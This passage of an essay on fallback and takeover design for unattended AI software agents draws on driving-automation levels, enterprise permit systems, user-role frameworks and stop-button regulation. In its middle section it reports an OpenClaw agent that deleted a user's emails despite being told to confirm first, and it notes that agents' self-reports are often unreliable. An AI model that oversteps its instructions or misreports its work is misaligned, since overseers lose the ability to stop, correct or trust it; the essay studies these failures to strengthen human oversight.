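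By default, the agent should act on its guess if the guess passes the wait-or-guess rule, and undo its work if the unfinished part is small and recent. Undoing is safest right away and gets riskier as other people use what the agent has changed. In the locked table case, the agent can restore the old layout within seconds, before anybody depends on the new one. In the migration case, moving login back to the old database would have locked out every customer who had set a new password since the switch.

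Users can help by telling the agent when they won't answer. A car designed to wait for its driver stops safely whether she refuses to take over or stays silent, so refusing adds nothing. But an agent may allow hours for an answer, and a "Not tonight" button would let it shut down the rented machines after one minute instead of 90.

The two researchers who criticised Level 3 also suggested that the car should brake gently as it sends its request, to get the driver's attention and give her more time. An agent can similarly limit itself to reversible steps from the moment it asks. It loses little if the user answers quickly, and it's already close to a safe pause if she never does.

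### An agent its user couldn't stop

The agent can also be the one that doesn't respond. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. She had to run to the computer the agent was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

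Yue was an expert, she was awake and watching, and she knew exactly what she wanted the agent to do. She lacked only a control that worked from where she was. She needed less than a driver taking over a car does, because stopping an agent doesn't require knowing what it has done. A single button on her phone would have been enough, provided it acted on the program that runs the agent's commands. If it only sent the model another message, the agent might not read it until it had finished deleting.

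She called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it checked with her as instructed, and then used it on her much larger real inbox. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", which occur when an agent automatically summarizes a long conversation. Most likely, such a summary omitted her instruction to ask first.

If so, a default for unanswered questions would not have helped, because the agent no longer had any record that it needed to ask. A rule kept outside the conversation is harder to lose. OpenClaw keeps its approval setting for commands outside the conversation, and the model can make it stricter for a particular command but can't loosen it. It isn't clear whether Yue's agent deleted the emails through commands that this setting would have covered.

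## Arguments for keeping, changing or dropping the takeover request

Designers of software agents can copy the takeover request from Level 3 cars, adapt it or leave it out. The case for leaving it out fits into four premises:

1. A takeover request works as a fallback only if the person is receptive while the system runs.
2. Users of unattended agents are not receptive.
3. A takeover request works as a fallback only if what the person can see, together with her general skill, is enough to continue.
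4. Half-finished software work needs context that neither supplies.

If all four are true, a takeover request cannot be an unattended agent's fallback.

Each of these arguments supports the conclusion on its own. A takeover request fails as a fallback if nobody is receptive to it, and also if the user responds quickly but lacks the context to take over. Anyone who wants to keep it for that purpose has to answer both arguments. An agent may still ask its user to finish the work, as long as nothing depends on her doing so in time.

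### How well the premises hold

Some tasks need a receptive person as the agent's fallback, but fewer than it first seems, because software can often wait. An agent that can wait has already reached a safe pause, so its user can answer at any time. She isn't its fallback, just as a passenger isn't the fallback in a Level 4 car. Where the pause isn't safe, as with the hotel room held for 30 minutes, the agent does need someone to respond in time.

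The claim that users aren't receptive doesn't hold for engineers on call, so a company can address it by scheduling people to answer requests. Suppose its agents send 12 requests an hour at random times, and each takes 10 minutes on average, which is enough work for two people. With three people on shift, a request waits 4.4 minutes on average, and about one in ten waits longer than 15 minutes. With four, the average wait falls below a minute, and fewer than one in a hundred wait that long. Keeping one person on shift day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs, so keeping four on shift takes about 17, and each person has no requests to answer half the time. A large company may find this worthwhile, but a single developer can't do it. The estimated waits assume that requests arrive independently, which they don't when an outage affects many agents at once.

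A rota must also give the job to a particular person. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop running machines, describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, was caught in its steps and died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which everyone there was allowed to press but nobody had the job of pressing.

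Regulators approve Level 3 cars even though drivers have to rebuild their awareness when they take over, and sometimes do so poorly. This may make it seem too strict to require that sight and skill be enough, but a driver mostly lacks time, while the engineer with the half-finished migration lacked facts that weren't in the repository.

A better objection is that the person acting as fallback may stop the task instead of continuing it, as J3016 allows in a car and as Summer Yue wanted to do with her agent. Stopping usually takes less knowledge, so the premise should require only enough to continue *or to stop safely*. In the migration, even stopping safely takes context, because moving login back to the old database would lock out 212 customers.

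The last premise, that the context is missing, would be false if the agent left the person a good enough briefing. The experiments support this only in part. A second agent with short notes needed less effort but still failed to solve most of the unfinished tasks, and agents' own reports are often unreliable.

A second agent could also supply the context by reading the whole log. But if that agent can finish the migration, it is the fallback, and no person has to take over. If it can't, because only a person can make some decision, a clarifying question is enough.

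The remedies for receptivity and for context are also hard to combine. The engineer on call is receptive but didn't set the task, and the developer who set it is asleep. The developer could write down his intentions for the engineer beforehand, but instructions clear enough for a stranger, such as "treat different billing addresses as different customers", are usually clear enough for the agent too, so it has no reason to ask. The combination works best for technical faults, which a skilled stranger can repair without knowing much about the purpose of the work.

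### Keeping a middle level

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), by an IBM executive in France, keeps a level between constant supervision and full autonomy. In its AAM/5C design (Autonomic Architecture Model / 5 Capabilities), agents look after the components of a large company's computer systems but can only propose actions. A separate component checks each proposal against signed company policies and decides whether to allow it. Another component issues a permit for that action, and a checkpoint in front of the affected system refuses anything without a valid permit.

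Goujon grades such systems from Level 0, where people do everything by hand, to Level 4, an idea borrowed from J3016. At Level 3, the system carries out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and passes everything outside its domain to staff "sized to absorb the flow of escalations". The domain in which a policy is valid replaces the operational design domain, and rollback to a stable state replaces the minimal risk condition. Agents may act on their own only if they can reverse the action in less than five minutes. Irreversible actions always go to a person, however minor they are.

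For the duplicate accounts, the agent would then merge the clear pairs while a copy of the records exists, send the 400 uncertain pairs to whoever is on shift, and never delete the old records itself.

Goujon argues that people can't watch everything, because the engineers who run large systems lose track of long chains of services that call one another and keep changing. Goujon wants these engineers to write the policies and deal with exceptions. Current practice is some way from this. People check 69% of the decisions that agents make in large enterprises, according to a Dynatrace survey that Goujon cites.

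The book is a proposal that has not been peer reviewed, and Goujon presents its performance figures as targets to be tested. It addresses the receptivity problem with the rota, which has the drawbacks described above, and the context problem with rollback, which removes the half-finished work so that nobody has to understand it. Rollback works only if undoing the work is harmless, and switching the migration's login service back would do damage even within the five-minute limit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT operations, adds that a failed rollback becomes more serious once agents can carry out changes themselves, though it offers this as a qualitative rule, not a measurement.

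ExxonMobil researchers Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* against applying driving automation levels to AI agents, because such scales merge what a system can do with what its owner should allow it to do. They rate the two separately. An agent's capability sets the highest permission level it could receive, and reviewers then lower the level until they find the risk acceptable. If they can't accept the risk even at the lowest level, they send the agent back for redesign.

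Zheng and colleagues' scale still has a middle level, "mind on". People set the goal and the limits in advance, don't watch the steps, and remain available for exceptions. The definition doesn't include a time limit for responding. Zheng and colleagues also allow irreversible actions at this level, which Goujon never lets an agent take alone. They expect most agents to stay at lower levels, where a person supervises or approves the work.

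A person can also be useful without being receptive if the agent knows when she will be there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends choosing intervention points in advance based on risk and reversibility, reviewing actions in batches, and loosening approval rules for agents that have proved reliable. A developer who checks in at ten at night and seven in the morning could work this way, though the agent would still need to pause safely if something came up in between.

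### Defining levels by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to work without its user. They treat this as a choice, separate from how capable the agent is, and distinguish five roles for the user:

| Role | What the user does | Direct takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and leads the work, with help on request | Already in control |
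| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | At any point |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and states preferences | May not be possible |
| Approver | Supplies passwords, approves consequential actions, resolves failures | Not a required control |
| Observer | Reads the activity log | None, only an emergency off switch |

They follow one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through all five roles. A collaborator who sees the agent stuck in an endless search can take over and finish that part herself. A consultant can pause the agent, ask for changes and tell it to repeat a step, but may be unable to do the work herself. An approver hears from the agent only when it is blocked, for example when an analysis tool needs an access key. If she doesn't have the key, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool.

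Users become less able to take over as an agent becomes more autonomous, but this doesn't happen in cars. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the person at SAE Level 4 as having the option to take control without being required to. Missing context could explain the difference. A passenger who takes the wheel can see the road, but a consultant who takes over a report would have to find out which sources the agent rejected and why. Feng, McDonald and Zhang require a shared view of progress at the collaborator level, where they also require that control can pass both ways.

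The restriction also matters less than it seems for some kinds of work. A consultant may have no button for taking control of a coding agent, but she can stop it, open the files and edit them. She does, however, lack the agent's account of what it was doing.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose measuring an agent's autonomy level with a user on standby. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it does too badly, the user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. Because the standby user is always ready to respond, an agent could be rated approver-level and still fail every night because the real approver is asleep. Testers could detect this problem by delaying the standby user's replies by seven hours.

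Autonomy levels of any kind may also be a poor guide to what a user can do when something goes wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both of the autonomy levels it compared. Whether users could see, stop or undo a failure depended on the agent's setup as well as the model. Yue's case fits this finding, since she could have stopped the same agent from her computer but not from her phone. The autonomy level still affected how far a failure spread and whether anyone could undo it.

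### Requiring a takeover control by law

Feng and Zhang also contributed to *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which proposes regulating agents' user interfaces. It examines 22 agent systems and identifies six features that rules could require. One feature combines *interruption*, which lets the user pause or stop the agent at any time, with *takeover*, which lets her do the work herself, either in the agent's browser or for particular steps of its plan.

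Feng, Kim and colleagues want rules requiring takeover controls, mainly because they think the agent shouldn't be the only one to decide when a person gets involved. Evidence that agents often fail to ask questions when they lack information supports this view. Several countries already have a similar rule requiring marketing emails to carry an unsubscribe button. Many developers already offer takeover controls because users like them, but the rules are meant to keep developers from removing these controls for convenience or under market pressure. However, Feng, Kim and colleagues would start with features that developers have little reason to build, so takeover controls might not come first.

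They leave open what should happen to an action in progress when the user takes over. The agent could abort it at once or finish the current step, and someone may then have to undo earlier steps. If a user interrupts a merge of two customer accounts halfway through, the orders may end up in one account and the address in the other.

The European Union's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that halts them "in a safe state". The designer of a high-risk agent therefore has to build much the same safe pause that the agent would need when nobody answers a takeover request. Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of 40 legal and policy documents on AI. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

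Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop would have been possible, those involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to do so. This supports the demand for controls on agents, as far as the models' classifications can be trusted. But the escalator had a working button, so a rule that requires only a button may not ensure that there is someone to press it.

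### Leaving out the middle level

A designer could instead allow only agents that somebody watches and agents that can stop safely by themselves. No agent would then rely on a person who isn't watching but is expected to respond to a takeover request. Some carmakers have moved this way, from Level 3 driving automation to Levels 2 and 4, though mainly because of cost and weak demand.

For software agents in general, this position is an inference, because none of the literature discussed here argues for it outright. The closest is Tan's *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), which concerns AI that rewrites a computer system's own code, such as the rule that decides which data to keep in fast memory. Tan draws a warning from the history of driving automation, where handing control back to a person proved so awkward that engineers found it easier to build cars that reach a safe state alone. He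 recommends that designers keep a tested version of the program without AI that the system can return to, instead of relying on a person under time pressure.

According to Tan, this guarantee holds only if the switch back is quick and reversible and doesn't corrupt any data that the two versions share. A memory rule easily meets this condition, because the old rule can work with whatever data is there. The migration doesn't, because the old database lacks the new passwords. The two-level design would forbid such a migration unless somebody watched it or the agent had a safe stopping point at every stage.

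Agents that users must watch are a problem too. Tan calls SAE Level 2 the worst level, where a person is supposed to watch a system that seldom fails, and the person gradually stops paying attention. Agent users also find watching tiring and drift to other tabs. If Tan is right, dropping the middle level would push the harder tasks into the watched arrangement, which he trusts least.

The two-level design would also rule out some arrangements that probably work. In the live outage, an on-call engineer who hadn't watched the agent could still take over within 15 minutes. Goujon, and Zheng and colleagues, would allow this. Their disagreement with the two-level design is partly about definitions, but also about whether companies can keep such people ready and whether those people understand enough when they arrive.

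Both sides also need agents that can detect when a task is beyond their abilities. Tan thinks this is harder than doing the task. Even an agent with a perfect safe pause won't use it if it wrongly judges that the work is going well, and agents that check their own results miss many of their errors.

### Two meanings of "takeover"

Some of these authors seem to disagree only because they use "takeover" for different things. It can mean the system's fallback, when the system can no longer do the task and depends on the person to act, or the user's right to take control whenever she likes.

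| | System's fallback | User's right |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The system | The user |
| What the user must do beforehand | Stay receptive | Nothing |
| What the system needs | Enough warning, and a way to hold on until she acts | A control within her reach, and a clean way to stop |
| If she does nothing | The task is stuck or in danger | The work continues |

The user of a Level 3 car must respond to a takeover request, and she may also take the wheel without one. At Level 4, she may still take the wheel but no longer has to respond to a request. An AI agent can also rely on its user without giving her control. For example, an approver may have to supply a password before the work can go on, yet have no way to do the work herself.

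The confusion may affect users as well as authors. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A user who sees a button marked "Take over" can't tell from the label whether taking over is optional or the agent is waiting for her.

Several of the positions are compatible once the meanings are separated. Tan's preference for a fallback that needs no person doesn't conflict with a rule that requires a takeover button. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points to nuclear false alarms that came to light only because people compared different warning systems, and argues that people should keep the ability to say no to an agent. This supports the user's right to intervene, but it supports relying on people as the fallback only if they are on duty, as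 those who checked the nuclear alarms presumably were. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a person in the loop often impractical, for example because decisions come too fast. That is a reason not to depend on the user's answer, but it doesn't justify removing the stop button.

Other disagreements remain whichever meaning one uses. A law requiring a takeover control on every agent would ban a consultant-level agent without one, while a law requiring only a way to interrupt the agent would allow it. Goujon would also disagree with Zheng and colleagues about whether an agent may ever take an irreversible step that no person has approved.

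Of the four premises, those about receptivity apply only to the fallback, because a user who takes control unprompted is already present, while those about context apply to both meanings. If the engineer had woken at two in the morning, disliked what she saw and taken over the migration herself, nobody would have had to reach her, but she would still have needed to know about the passwords and the backups.
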